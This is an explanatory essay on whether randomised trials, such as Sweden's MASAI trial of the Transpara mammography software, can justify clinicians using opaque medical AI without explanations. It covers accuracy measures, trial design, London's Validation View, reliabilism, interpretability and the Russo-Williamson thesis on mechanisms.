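# Randomised trials of medical AI and whether good outcomes justify trusting opaque models

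## Opaque medical AI and how a randomised trial tests it

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in patient data, such as an X-ray, a video of the inside of the bowel or a health record, and gives clinicians an output, such as a risk score or a mark on an image. Most tools that read images use deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or even billions of adjustable numbers that a computer has tuned on past cases. Nobody, including the developers, can trace a given output back to features and reasons that a person can follow, so philosophers call these models opaque. Researchers now test some of these tools much as they test drugs, in randomised trials, which assign people by chance to different kinds of care and compare what happens to them. Some trials have had good results, but philosophers and doctors disagree about whether such results are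 enough to justify using an opaque model.

### One mammogram from image to biopsy

Between April 2021 and December 2022, four screening sites in southwest Sweden enrolled women in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in breast screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) includes an X-ray image from one participant, whose case shows where the software is used in the screening process.

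A standard examination consists of two views of each breast. Once the images were in the hospital's archive, a random number generator assigned hers to AI-supported reading, and they went to Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program uses convolutional neural networks, a type of network suited to images, to mark suspicious regions on the mammograms and give them raw scores of up to 98. The highest raw score determines the examination's overall score, from 1 to 10. The manufacturer has calibrated that scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations get each score. A 10 therefore places an examination in roughly the most suspicious tenth, where the chance of cancer is still far below 100%. This woman's examination scored 10, and the program marked a region around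 a small mass with spiky edges, with a raw score of 84.

Under the trial's rules, two radiologists read mammograms with a score of 10, and one read those with lower scores. The readers could see the overall score from the start, but they could see the marks and regional scores only by switching them on after going through the images. They could then clear the woman, recall her for tests, or pass a hard case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. They recalled her. *AI-aided detection of malignant lesions in mammography screening* lists more X-ray images, an ultrasound scan and a needle biopsy as the steps after a recall at another Swedish hospital group. In MASAI, cancer diagnoses were based on pathologists' reports on the tissue. The woman had an invasive tumour 5 mm across that had not reached the lymph nodes.

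The radiologists made every recall decision and often overruled the software. They were told to recall every woman whose score fell in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. When the US regulator, the FDA (2024), cleared a later version of Transpara, the labelling likewise included a warning against managing patients solely on the program's analysis.

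### What nobody knows about the score

One could try to explain why the score is 84 and not 40 by following the network's arithmetic. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Pixel values go in at one end and a score comes out at the other. Training sets the weights. An algorithm starts from initial values, measures how far the outputs are from the known answers, and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. For Transpara, the known answers came from a large database of biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue. Developers then check the finished network on images it was not trained on.

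Anyone who had the weights could recompute the 84 exactly. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense. But people lack an interpretation of its calculations. In a simple regression, where a risk score is a weighted sum of age, breast density and family history, each term stands for something real, and a reader can see how much it contributes. Nobody assigned such meanings to the intermediate quantities in a trained network, and generally nobody can say afterwards what they represent about breast tissue.

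Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle. ScreenPoint does not share Transpara's source code, so outside researchers cannot inspect it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) counts restricted access as one source of opacity and complexity beyond human comprehension as another. Publishing the code would remove only the first. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) adds that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how a network acquired its weights, partly because small differences in the starting values or the training data can lead to very different results. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this ignorance is irreducible. The more immediate problem for a radiologist looking at a score of 84 is not knowing what real-world patterns the network encodes, which Stein and Raidl call prediction opacity.

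"We don't know how it works" can mean several things, and what a trial can make up for depends on which one is meant.

A person may not know which features the model uses. The mark on the mammogram shows where the software found something suspicious, but not whether the score depends on the spiky outline, the brightness, the texture of the tissue around the mass, or some pattern for which radiology has no name. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, makes this complaint about heat maps, which colour the pixels that most influenced an output but don't show clinicians what to see there.

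A person may also not know why those features predict disease. Suppose engineers established that the score of 84 rests mainly on the spiky outline. Why spiky outlines go with cancer would still be a question for pathologists. If the score turned out to rest on a faint texture far from any lump, there might be no answer. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan calls this kind of missing evidence "link uncertainty", meaning a lack of empirical support for the connection between a model and the thing it models. She argues that this, more than the complexity of networks, keeps people from understanding the world through them.

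People may also not know when an opaque model will fail. A feature can predict cancer well in one hospital's images and badly in another's, for instance if it is a shortcut like a scanner label that happened to go with cancer in the training data. Knowing the features would help people foresee such failures, but Grote points out that transparency is, strictly speaking, neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to stay accurate in new places. Large and varied training data might keep a model accurate even if nobody knows which features it uses, and a change of patients or equipment can make any statistical model less accurate, including a regression with three readable terms.

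### Accuracy, and what it leaves out

The usual measures of accuracy are easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have breast cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalls. In the table, this is 60 of 80, or 75%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it does not recall, 9,780 of 9,920, or 98.6%. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, 60 of 200, or 30%. Researchers report all three with a confidence interval because they are estimates from a limited number of people. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The interval for sensitivity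 is wide, roughly 64% to 84%, because only 80 women had cancer.

Researchers cannot count the 20 missed cancers on the day of the screen. They learn about them mostly from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due, so a reliable estimate of sensitivity takes a year or two of follow-up.

Developers can get accuracy figures much faster from stored images whose outcomes they already know. For the later version of Transpara, ScreenPoint used 10,207 stored examinations that had played no part in development, 1,350 of them with biopsy-proven cancer. On ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, with the threshold set for 97% specificity, the software located 80.8% of the cancers. About 13% of the stored examinations contained cancer, compared with 0.8% in the invented programme above. With the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, about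 80% of flagged examinations would contain cancer in the stored set, but only about 18% in the programme, because cancer is rarer there.

A better choice of stored images removes that distortion. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used Transpara 1.7.0, the version from the Swedish trial, on examinations from a whole screening population, none of which had been used to train or test any model. But radiologists had read those mammograms long before, without the software, and had already recalled the women or sent them home. A study like this can establish which score each examination would have received, but not what a radiologist would have done on seeing the score, let alone what would have happened to the patient.

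Even when an AI is more accurate, readers may dismiss its correct marks or believe its wrong ones, and the additional cancers it finds may be ones that doctors would have treated just as successfully a year later. Grote therefore credits those who want medical AI judged by clinical outcomes, since greater diagnostic accuracy may not improve health.

### What assigning by chance achieves

To find the effect on patients, one might compare hospitals that use an AI tool with hospitals that do not. The trouble is that hospitals which buy such tools may also have more experienced radiologists or healthier patients. A little notation makes the problem exact. Let Y₁ be what happens to a woman if her mammogram is read with AI and Y₀ what happens if it is read without. Each woman has both possible outcomes, but only one ever occurs. Writing E for an average, the difference between the two groups of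 patients is

E[Y₁ | AI] − E[Y₀ | no AI] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | AI] + (E[Y₀ | AI] − E[Y₀ | no AI]).

The first term on the right is the effect of AI reading on the women who had it. The term in brackets is bias, which is how much the groups would have differed even if nobody had used AI. When chance alone assigns women to groups, their prospects cannot influence the assignment, so the bias is zero on average, leaving the average effect of the assigned care.

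This argument does not depend on how the AI arrives at its scores, and it would hold equally if a radiologist produced them. A trial can therefore support a causal conclusion about an opaque tool. It provides difference-making evidence, which is evidence that an outcome changes when people receive the intervention, whatever the reason.

Randomisation makes the two groups alike only on average, so chance leaves small imbalances in any single trial. In MASAI, the mean age was 55.1 in both groups, and 1,071 women in the AI group had a history of breast cancer, compared with 1,102 in the other group. But the AI group had 6,898 women aged 55 to 59, while the comparison group had 6,650. Such imbalances arise in both measured and unmeasured causes of the outcome, and the confidence interval allows for them. The Swedish radiologists also rolled a die before each reading session to decide which group's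 images they would read, so that the better readers would not end up reading mostly one group's images.

Randomisation protects the comparison from bias only at the start. Bias can return if many patients leave one group, or if the people who judge the outcomes know which group each patient is in and let it sway them. Losses were negligible in MASAI, where the analysis excluded 19 of 105,934 women.

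The care assigned to women in the AI group combined the software, a cut-off for calling in a second reader, instructions about very high scores, and radiologists who knew that AI was in use. The software failed for 342 of these women, who received ordinary reading instead. The analysis kept them in the AI group because a hospital adopting the software would also have to deal with such failures. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance is therefore an effect of the whole package, and the trial does not show how much each part contributed.

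### Margins and endpoints

Before a trial starts, researchers choose its endpoint, the outcome it is designed to measure, and decide what would count as success. For a new drug, success usually means doing better than the old one. An AI tool that halves the reading work may be worth having if patients do no worse, so trials of such tools often aim for non-inferiority. A trial can make it implausible that the new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, though no trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal.

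If all of the 20 missed cancers per 10,000 women in the table surface as interval cancers, a margin of 20% would allow the new method up to 24. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of new to old lies below 1.20. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 0.88 for MASAI, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the new method passes. Because the interval also includes 1, the result does not show that AI reading reduces interval cancers. No statistical method supplies the margin, so somebody has to judge how much worse a result can be and still count as no worse.

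Breast screening aims to prevent deaths and severe illness, but measuring these takes many years and enormous numbers of women. Trials therefore mostly rely on surrogate endpoints, which stand in for the outcomes that matter to patients. The number of cancers found is one example. Surrogates can mislead. Suppose that in the invented programme an AI tool leads radiologists to 20 more cancers, all so slow-growing that they would never have caused symptoms. (The table counts these women as free of cancer, because nobody had found it.) Detected cancers rise from 60 to 80, and sensitivity rises from 75% to 80% because 80 of the 100 known cancers have now been detected. Both measures improve, but no woman is better off, and 20 have had treatment they did not need. The interval cancer rate would not have changed, which is a reason to prefer it as an endpoint, though it too is a surrogate for illness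 and death.

### If the trial comes out well

Suppose a large, carefully run trial has none of these weaknesses, uses an endpoint that patients would choose, and clearly favours an opaque tool. The result establishes that, on average, care with that version of the software did more good than care without it for those patients in those hospitals. The researchers still do not know which features the scores depend on or why those features are associated with disease. All they know about the tool's failures is that they were not common or serious enough during the trial to cancel the benefit.

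Should a hospital want anything more before it adopts the tool, or a radiologist before acting on an output of 84? Duede thinks that when a high-stakes decision such as a diagnosis is based on an opaque output, being unable to explain that output can raise reasonable doubt about whether the decision is justified. The philosopher Sune Holm calls the two main answers the Validation View, that testing to the standards for drugs and devices is enough, and the Explanation View, that a clinician also needs to know why the model produced the output.

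## The argument that good outcomes are enough

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for the Validation View in 2019, before Holm had named the view. London was answering people who expect any medical expert, human or machine, to justify a recommendation from medical principles. Structural engineers can do something similar when they explain why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness, because they know the relevant physics almost completely. London thinks that medical knowledge is rarely that complete.

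1. Much medical knowledge is associational, weak in theory and opaque. Doctors know that patients tend to improve after a treatment, but often not why, and they can't always spell out their own reasoning either.
2. Medicine still accepts treatments with unknown mechanisms once good trials have shown that they help.
3. Opaque AI models are in the same condition. They learn associations from data, nobody builds a theory of the disease into them, and nobody can follow how they reach an output.
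4. Medicine should hold AI to the standard it uses for other interventions.
5. So if good trials show that an opaque model helps patients when doctors use it for a particular task, doctors may use it for that task without an explanation of its outputs.

The fourth step is mostly implicit, and Grote reads it as a complaint about double standards. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether explanations are necessary and found no consensus and no trend over time. They describe London as the figurehead of the side that thinks they are not.

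His evidence for the first two steps comes largely from drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. He also cites doctors' own judgement. A physician who decides that a trial result doesn't quite apply to an elderly patient with several illnesses relies on associations that her colleagues can't inspect.

London also makes the stronger claim that explanations have often led medicine astray. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed cutting out as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, at a time when many expected vitamins to protect against cancer, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because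 people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates. These cases show that a plausible mechanism is weak evidence without a trial, but not that trial results alone are enough for everything a doctor has to decide.

In a popular counterexample, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported on a neural network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death more accurately than the alternatives, but rated those with asthma as safer than average. They were in fact safer, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted the risk of death under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task, deciding who needs care. Developers should define the task and test the model on it.

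That seems right, but the test itself might harm patients. More hospital records would only have confirmed the network's predictions, since the asthmatics in those records had also had intensive care. A trial that sent home patients the network rated low-risk could have exposed the problem, but it could also have harmed the asthmatics in it. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the problem before the trial began.

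London's conclusion is narrower than the claim that good outcomes are enough. He wants developers to check a model on several data sets and look for the conditions in which it fails. He does not consider high accuracy on stored images sufficient, and also wants trials that compare the model with standard care on clinically important endpoints, followed by repeated audits.

### What the two views claim

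Holm (2023) defines both views more precisely in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Under the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using an opaque output if the tool has passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and medical devices. Under the Explanation View, she is justified only if she has access to an after-the-fact explanation that lets her understand the output. The views therefore disagree about validated outputs that come without an explanation. Both could be wrong, because a clinician might need more than validation without needing an explanation of the output. For example, she might need to know whether anyone has tried the tool on patients like hers.

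The phrase "drugs and medical devices" also covers products approved on very different evidence. Regulators usually expect randomised trials of a new drug. In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023), including London, point out that the FDA approved a large proportion of AI systems on retrospective performance alone, meaning tests on past data. Holm's Validation View, taken literally, would let clinicians rely on those systems, while London's argument would not.

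Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) give a different reason for the Validation View in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current methods for explaining opaque models are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and they recommend rigorous validation in as many different populations as possible instead. A heat map doesn't show which feature of the coloured area affected the model's output, so critics expect clinicians to assume that it was whatever they see there themselves. The methods also only approximate the model, which is one reason Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, caution against requiring them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) reply, in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, that an approximation can still be useful. They cite an experiment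 in which radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw heat maps.

Even if critics are right that the available explanations are poor, validation may not be enough. Someone who thinks explanations are necessary could conclude that doctors shouldn't use opaque models until better explanations exist. So defenders of the Validation View have to say why doctors can do without explanations, and they usually appeal to evidence-based medicine. According to Grote, this movement ranks randomised trials at or near the top and expert opinion at the bottom, and values laboratory studies of mechanism mainly for interpreting the results of clinical studies. If explaining a model is like explaining how a drug works, an explanation is worth having when it improves care and has no special value otherwise.

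### Justification from a good record

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, offers a reason to believe the outputs of an opaque model with a good record. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Most people, for example, recognise their friends' faces without being able to explain how. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the idea to medical AI and give four kinds of grounds for trusting an algorithm's results: verification and validation, checks that it is robust, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Grote suggests that London is an outcome reliabilist, who looks at whether patients do better, while Durán and Jongsma are closer to process reliabilists.

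Grote finds their account too vague to apply. Their formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be correct than an unreliable one, so a model only slightly better than a bad one would count as reliable.

An older difficulty for reliabilism, known as the generality problem, is deciding which process to judge. Suppose a model classifies 97% of 900 ordinary mammograms correctly, but only 70% of 100 mammograms from women with breast implants. Its overall accuracy is 94.3%. When a radiologist accepts its output for a woman with implants, her process could be described as 94.3% reliable or 70% reliable, depending on whether we count all mammograms or only those from women with implants. The second figure is more relevant to her patient, but she will have it only if somebody measured accuracy separately for women with implants. With an opaque model, it is hard to know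 in advance which groups to measure separately.

Even a perfect answer to this problem would establish only what to believe. Durán and Jongsma accept that trusting an algorithm's results does not by itself justify acting on them. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) welcome this qualification but still see reasons to fear such algorithms.

### Belief or consent

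Holm's objection concerns the step from believing something to acting on it. He points out that doctors practising evidence-based medicine should combine the best evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values. The usual way to respect those values is shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient go through the evidence and decide what to do together.

Holm takes an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque AI ranks the treatments for a patient with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the side effects to expect. If the patient asks why this is more likely to go well than the alternatives, the clinician can say only that the system is very accurate and reliable. Holm thinks this does not justify deferring to the system.

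But Holm concedes that validation can give the clinician good reason to think the AI is right, and even that she may sometimes defer to it on that basis alone. So the example shows at most that a patient's informed choice requires an explanation, not that belief does.

Patients often make choices without that kind of understanding. Blackman and Veerapen compare opaque AI with idiopathic diagnoses, in which doctors identify a condition but do not know its cause. A patient with such a condition can still agree to a treatment after hearing its likely benefits and possible harms.

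Something similar could happen in the surgery case. Suppose a large trial found that, among women whom the system advised to have both breasts removed, those who had that operation were more likely to be alive after ten years than those who had a smaller one. If the patient knew the actual percentages and the side effects, she would have a good deal of evidence to base her decision on, even though nobody could say which features of her case produced the ranking.

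She might still not know what the developers counted as a good result, and the ranking depends on it. If they counted only survival, the system may rank the treatments differently from a woman who would accept some extra risk to keep her breasts. She needs to know that, but the developers can tell her without examining the network's computations. She may also want to know whether the system has her facts right. If the ranking depends on a family history that was entered wrongly, a faithful explanation of the output could reveal the mistake, which the trial result could not. The example therefore makes a good case for telling patients more than that a system is reliable, but a weaker one for explaining its computations.

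The objection also has less force for the tools that researchers have mostly tested in trials. A woman does not choose an operation based on a score of 84, because a biopsy can first provide evidence of cancer that doesn't depend on the software. Low scores are a harder case because in MASAI a single radiologist read those examinations, and a woman whom that radiologist cleared had no further test to correct a mistake. Few people would think she needed an explanation of the network's features, but she might reasonably want to know that only one radiologist had read her examination.

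### Where drugs and software differ

London's fourth step assumes that AI resembles drugs in the respects that matter. One critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen objects that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors went into her decision, even if she does not know how the drug works. If her patient were very unlike the people in the trials, she could decide against prescribing it. She doesn't know which factors went into an opaque model's recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the people in the training data, just as she would with the participants in a drug trial. This works for age or ethnicity, but less well for a change in image-processing software, which she may never hear about.

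Lithium is also less mysterious than the argument suggests. Doctors do not know exactly why it steadies mood, but they know that the kidneys remove it and that too much in the blood is poisonous, so they check kidney function and measure blood levels. This partial biology helps them foresee who will come to harm. For an opaque network, there may be no comparable knowledge of what goes on between the image and the score. (Whether a trial needs support from evidence of mechanism even to establish a cause, as the Russo-Williamson thesis has it, is a further dispute.)

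A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas developers can change software at any time. Regulators can partly address this by approving one locked version, but a locked model can still go wrong when its surroundings change. Grote gives the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left the model unable to grade many images. Grote thinks the comparison with drugs fails here, because researchers often expect a drug's effect to carry over from a trial to ordinary care if the trial included the relevant groups of patients, while a model may do worse at another hospital in the same city.

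The nearest equivalent to a drug's dose is the threshold at which a screening tool flags an image. Early drug studies look for a dose that is large enough to work and small enough to be safe. Developers can similarly raise or lower the threshold to trade missed cancers against false alarms. A trial at one threshold does not test all the others, just as a trial of one dose does not test every dose.

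The effect of a medical AI also depends on its users, because a risk score, unlike a swallowed tablet, does nothing until someone responds to it. McCradden and colleagues describe research on Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool's success relied heavily on nurses urging care teams to act on its outputs. Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote have written about what such dependence means for trial methods. Surgery is a better comparison here than drugs, since the result of an operation also depends on who performs it, and medicine runs randomised trials of operations anyway.

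These differences make it less certain that a benefit shown in a trial will carry over to another hospital's equipment, a later version of the model or different staff. They don't undermine the claim that a trial can show benefit without an explanation of how the model works.

In later work, London and McCradden accept much of this. They argue that whether a drug helps, does nothing or kills depends on the dose, the schedule and the patient. So researchers should test an "intervention ensemble", meaning the drug or model together with the knowledge and practices that make it useful. For AI, this includes the exact task, the performance the model must reach, the results in different groups of patients, the conditions of use and a plan for monitoring.

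McCradden and colleagues use the example of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in clinics without eye specialists. In the study that led to its approval, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%. But they note that nobody had yet tested whether patients got treatment sooner or had fewer problems with their sight, and they found no published account of continuing safety checks. By London's own standard, then, the evidence on outcomes did not yet justify using IDx-DR, one of the most celebrated medical AI systems.

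### An analogy that suggests a method

Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, make a more basic objection to the comparison. Some analogies support predictions. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that, because the other planets resemble the Earth in many ways, it was not unreasonable to think that they had living inhabitants too. His argument is only as strong as the link between the shared features and life. London can be read as making a similar argument. Drug development and machine learning both rely on associations, lack theory and are opaque, and trials work for drugs, so they should work for AI. But trials work for drugs in spite of those features, so finding the same features in AI gives no assurance that trials will be enough there.

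They think the analogy is more useful for generating a research strategy. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the relation between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. This gave biologists a method to try, though it didn't prove that the method would succeed.

They propose building a "learning ensemble" around each model, with three kinds of information. The first covers the conditions under which the model works, including the intended users, the equipment and the source of the data. The second covers performance, including why the developers chose a particular balance between false alarms and missed cases. The third covers what the output is for, because a model may be suitable for informing a doctor's decision but not for making it.

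Such an ensemble is meant to support two kinds of reliability. Ensemble-reliability means that the system works as intended under the conditions its developers specified. Use-reliability means that people elsewhere have the information to judge whether it will work for them. MASAI gives good evidence of ensemble-reliability for one version of Transpara, used with particular reading rules at four Swedish sites. A hospital in another country with different scanners also needs use-reliability.

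Ratti and Zuchowski are right about the logic, but London needs the analogy less than they suggest. Random assignment would let a trial measure the effect of an AI tool even if nobody had ever tested a drug. The analogy matters for the further claim that doctors should ask for nothing more than this measurement. The learning ensemble also has its own difficulty, because it is much harder to know which conditions to include when nobody knows which features a model uses. Researchers setting the boundaries for a drug can start from factors such as age and kidney function.

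### Models that people can read

Grote would address that difficulty by making models interpretable by design, which he considers the most promising remedy. He accepts that many drugs and machines in medicine are opaque, but worries that opacity in AI also leaves clinicians unsure when to overrule an output. In the strong form of interpretability by design, developers use a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree. In the moderate form, they keep a deep network but build in parts that people can follow. Grote finds the moderate form more promising in medicine, because simple models are unlikely to match the best deep networks on tasks such as reading images.

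His main example is a mammography model by Alina Jade Barnett and colleagues. Radiologists marked the edges of masses in some of the training images, and the developers penalised the network during training when it relied on irrelevant parts of the picture. For a new mass, the model highlights the region it is using and compares it with typical examples it has learned. A radiologist can then make a specific objection, such as that the edge doesn't look like the spiky ones in the examples. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the radiologists scored 0.91 at telling malignant from benign masses, and the model scored about 0.07 lower. Grote adds that it was unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, or whether clinicians would make fewer mistakes with the new model.

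The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Grote agrees that any loss of accuracy may be smaller than it looks, partly because many models score highly only because of quirks in the data used to rank them. He admits that this is an empirical question. Even if readable models do turn out to be less accurate, he would rather have a stable model that people understand reasonably well than one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others.

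McCradden and colleagues answer that interpretability is desirable but neither necessary nor sufficient. An interpretable model still needs a trial, since knowing that it relies on spiky edges does not show whether women benefit. Choosing a less accurate model because it is interpretable can also harm patients. In the invented screening programme with 80 cancers among 10,000 women, a fall in sensitivity from 75% to 70% would mean four more missed cancers. Whether that loss is justified depends on how often opaque models fail in ways that people could have foreseen if they had been able to read them, and on how many patients those failures would harm. Radiologists may also make better use of a model they can follow, so that the less accurate model does more good. A reliabilist could accept that and still hold that good outcomes are enough, because a randomised trial comparing the two models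 could show it.

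## Whether a trial result also needs evidence of mechanism

London assumes that a good trial can establish that a treatment works even if nobody knows how. A thesis that the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 seems to contradict him. As Williamson restates it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (2019), to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are appropriately correlated and that some mechanism explains the effect in terms of the cause and can account for the correlation. If Williamson is right, a trial of an opaque tool might establish only the correlation.

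### What the thesis requires

"Appropriately correlated" means that cause and effect are still correlated after researchers allow for potential confounders, which are other factors linked to both. If A is the treatment, B the outcome and C the set of potential confounders, the probability of B given A and C must differ from the probability of B given C alone. Random assignment lets researchers test for this without listing everything in C.

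Williamson uses "mechanism" broadly, to mean either a set of parts whose organised activity produces something, such as the heart pumping blood, or a process that carries a signal from one place to another, such as a pulse travelling down a pacemaker's wire. To establish a claim, in his sense, researchers must be confident both that it is true and that later evidence won't call it into question, so that they can use it as evidence for other claims. Doctors may reasonably act before a claim is established when a treatment is cheap or when failing to treat would have serious consequences.

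The word "normally" allows for awkward cases, such as a patient who gets a blood clot because nobody treated her. No physical process connects the missing treatment to the clot.

Researchers need to establish only that a mechanism exists, not what its parts are. This is the most important detail for opaque AI, and much of the dispute depends on it, but critics have sometimes missed it.

### Why a correlation might not be enough

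Williamson lists 13 possible explanations of a correlation between A and B, and only one is that A causes B. The others include chance, confounding, differences in how staff treat or measure the two groups, and "fishing", which means measuring so many outcomes that one is likely to differ by luck. Knowledge of mechanisms can help rule some of these out. For example, two large studies found a correlation between heavy mobile phone use and certain cancers, but the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for a mechanism weak and considered chance or bias the most likely explanation.

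Another argument, which Wilde (2023) describes in *The EBM+ movement*, is that doctors use causal claims both to predict, which requires a correlation, and to explain, which Russo and Williamson think requires a mechanism.

These arguments are most persuasive for studies without randomisation. The philosopher John Worrall argues that randomised trials have a similar problem, and Wilde illustrates Worrall's point with a lottery, where any given ticket will very probably lose but one of them may still win. Similarly, randomisation will probably balance any given cause of the outcome between two groups, but it may not balance all of them. With 20 independent factors, each with a 5% chance of a marked imbalance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

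The arithmetic is correct, but it undermines trial results less than it seems to. A trial's result depends on the combined effect of all the imbalances, many of which cancel out, and the confidence interval allows for that combined effect. Bias that enters after randomisation is a more serious worry. Wilde gives the example of a modified drug combination for chronic hepatitis C, on which patients did better in randomised trials. Flaws in the trials might have explained the difference, but separate evidence of how the modification acted against the virus helped to show that it was responsible.

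Williamson also uses a deliberately absurd example. In 2000 someone said a short prayer for a randomly chosen group of patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. The records showed that this group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Nobody should conclude that the prayer worked, and Williamson thinks this is because established science rules out any mechanism. A defender of trials could reply that any very improbable claim needs more than one positive result. On either account, background knowledge affects how much a trial can prove. AI reading is not improbable in this way, because a score on a screen can obviously change what a radiologist does.

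### How EBM+ would grade evidence

The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine ranks reasoning from mechanisms as the lowest level of evidence. Williamson, Wilde and others propose an approach called EBM+, which would keep the existing methods for judging clinical studies and add an equally careful assessment of mechanisms.

Reviewers using EBM+ begin with the clinical studies and rate the quality of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They then grade two claims about the people studied: that treatment and outcome are correlated, and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation. The seven grades are established, provisionally established, arguably true, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out and ruled out. A claim is established if reviewers have high confidence in it based on high-quality evidence, but only provisionally established if the evidence is of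 moderate quality. The claim that the treatment causes the outcome gets the lower of the two grades.

Suppose trials establish that patients on a new drug recover more often, but it is only arguably true that a mechanism accounts for this. Then it is also only arguably true that the drug causes recovery. The reviewers next look at mechanistic studies, such as laboratory experiments, scans, autopsies and animal research. If these establish the mechanism, the causal claim is established too. Finally, the reviewers grade the claim that the mechanism is similar enough in the patients doctors now want to treat.

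EBM+ can also reduce the need for trials. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply their blood with enough oxygen. In the early 1980s, observational studies suggested that a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body raised these babies' survival rate from about 20% to about 80%. Doctors also understood in detail how the machine worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. Williamson agrees with Worrall that the trials were arguably unnecessary.

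### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, objects that doctors have rightly accepted many treatments based on comparative clinical studies alone. He cites aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia, and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Nobody knew the mechanisms when doctors adopted these treatments, and some remain unknown.

Williamson doubts the history, since doctors had arguably established that aspirin and anaesthesia worked before anyone systematically compared them with alternatives. His main reply is that people can know a mechanism exists without knowing what it is. Suppose there are enough good, independent studies, they mostly agree, the effect is large, and nothing else scientists know counts against a mechanism. Once reviewers have excluded bias, chance and other explanations, they can conclude that the treatment works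 through some mechanism. Williamson accepts this reasoning but thinks real evidence very rarely meets all the conditions.

In 2011, Phyllis Illari had already drawn the distinction behind this reply, between what researchers need evidence of (correlations and mechanisms) and the methods of getting that evidence (such as trials and laboratory experiments). In principle, one method can provide evidence of both. Defenders of the thesis now call their position evidential pluralism. The University of Kent's *evidential pluralism* uses "object pluralism" for the requirement to establish both a correlation and a mechanism, and "study pluralism" for the advice to examine both association studies and mechanistic studies where they are available.

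This reply defends the thesis against Howick's cases but makes it less demanding. If enough good trials can establish a mechanism by elimination, London could accept the thesis and go on relying on trials. The disagreement matters more when trials are few, small or contradictory, or when nobody has run one, as with the many AI systems the FDA approved on past data.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Alex Broadbent's counterexample is harder to answer. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered whether a common cause might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. It concluded that smoking was a cause of the disease, and suggested public education and restrictions on smoking in public places, although nobody had yet confirmed how smoke produced tumours. Broadbent thinks the statistical studies were enough to establish the causal claim. Russo and Williamson had used the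 same history to argue that the claim needed both statistical evidence and evidence of mechanism.

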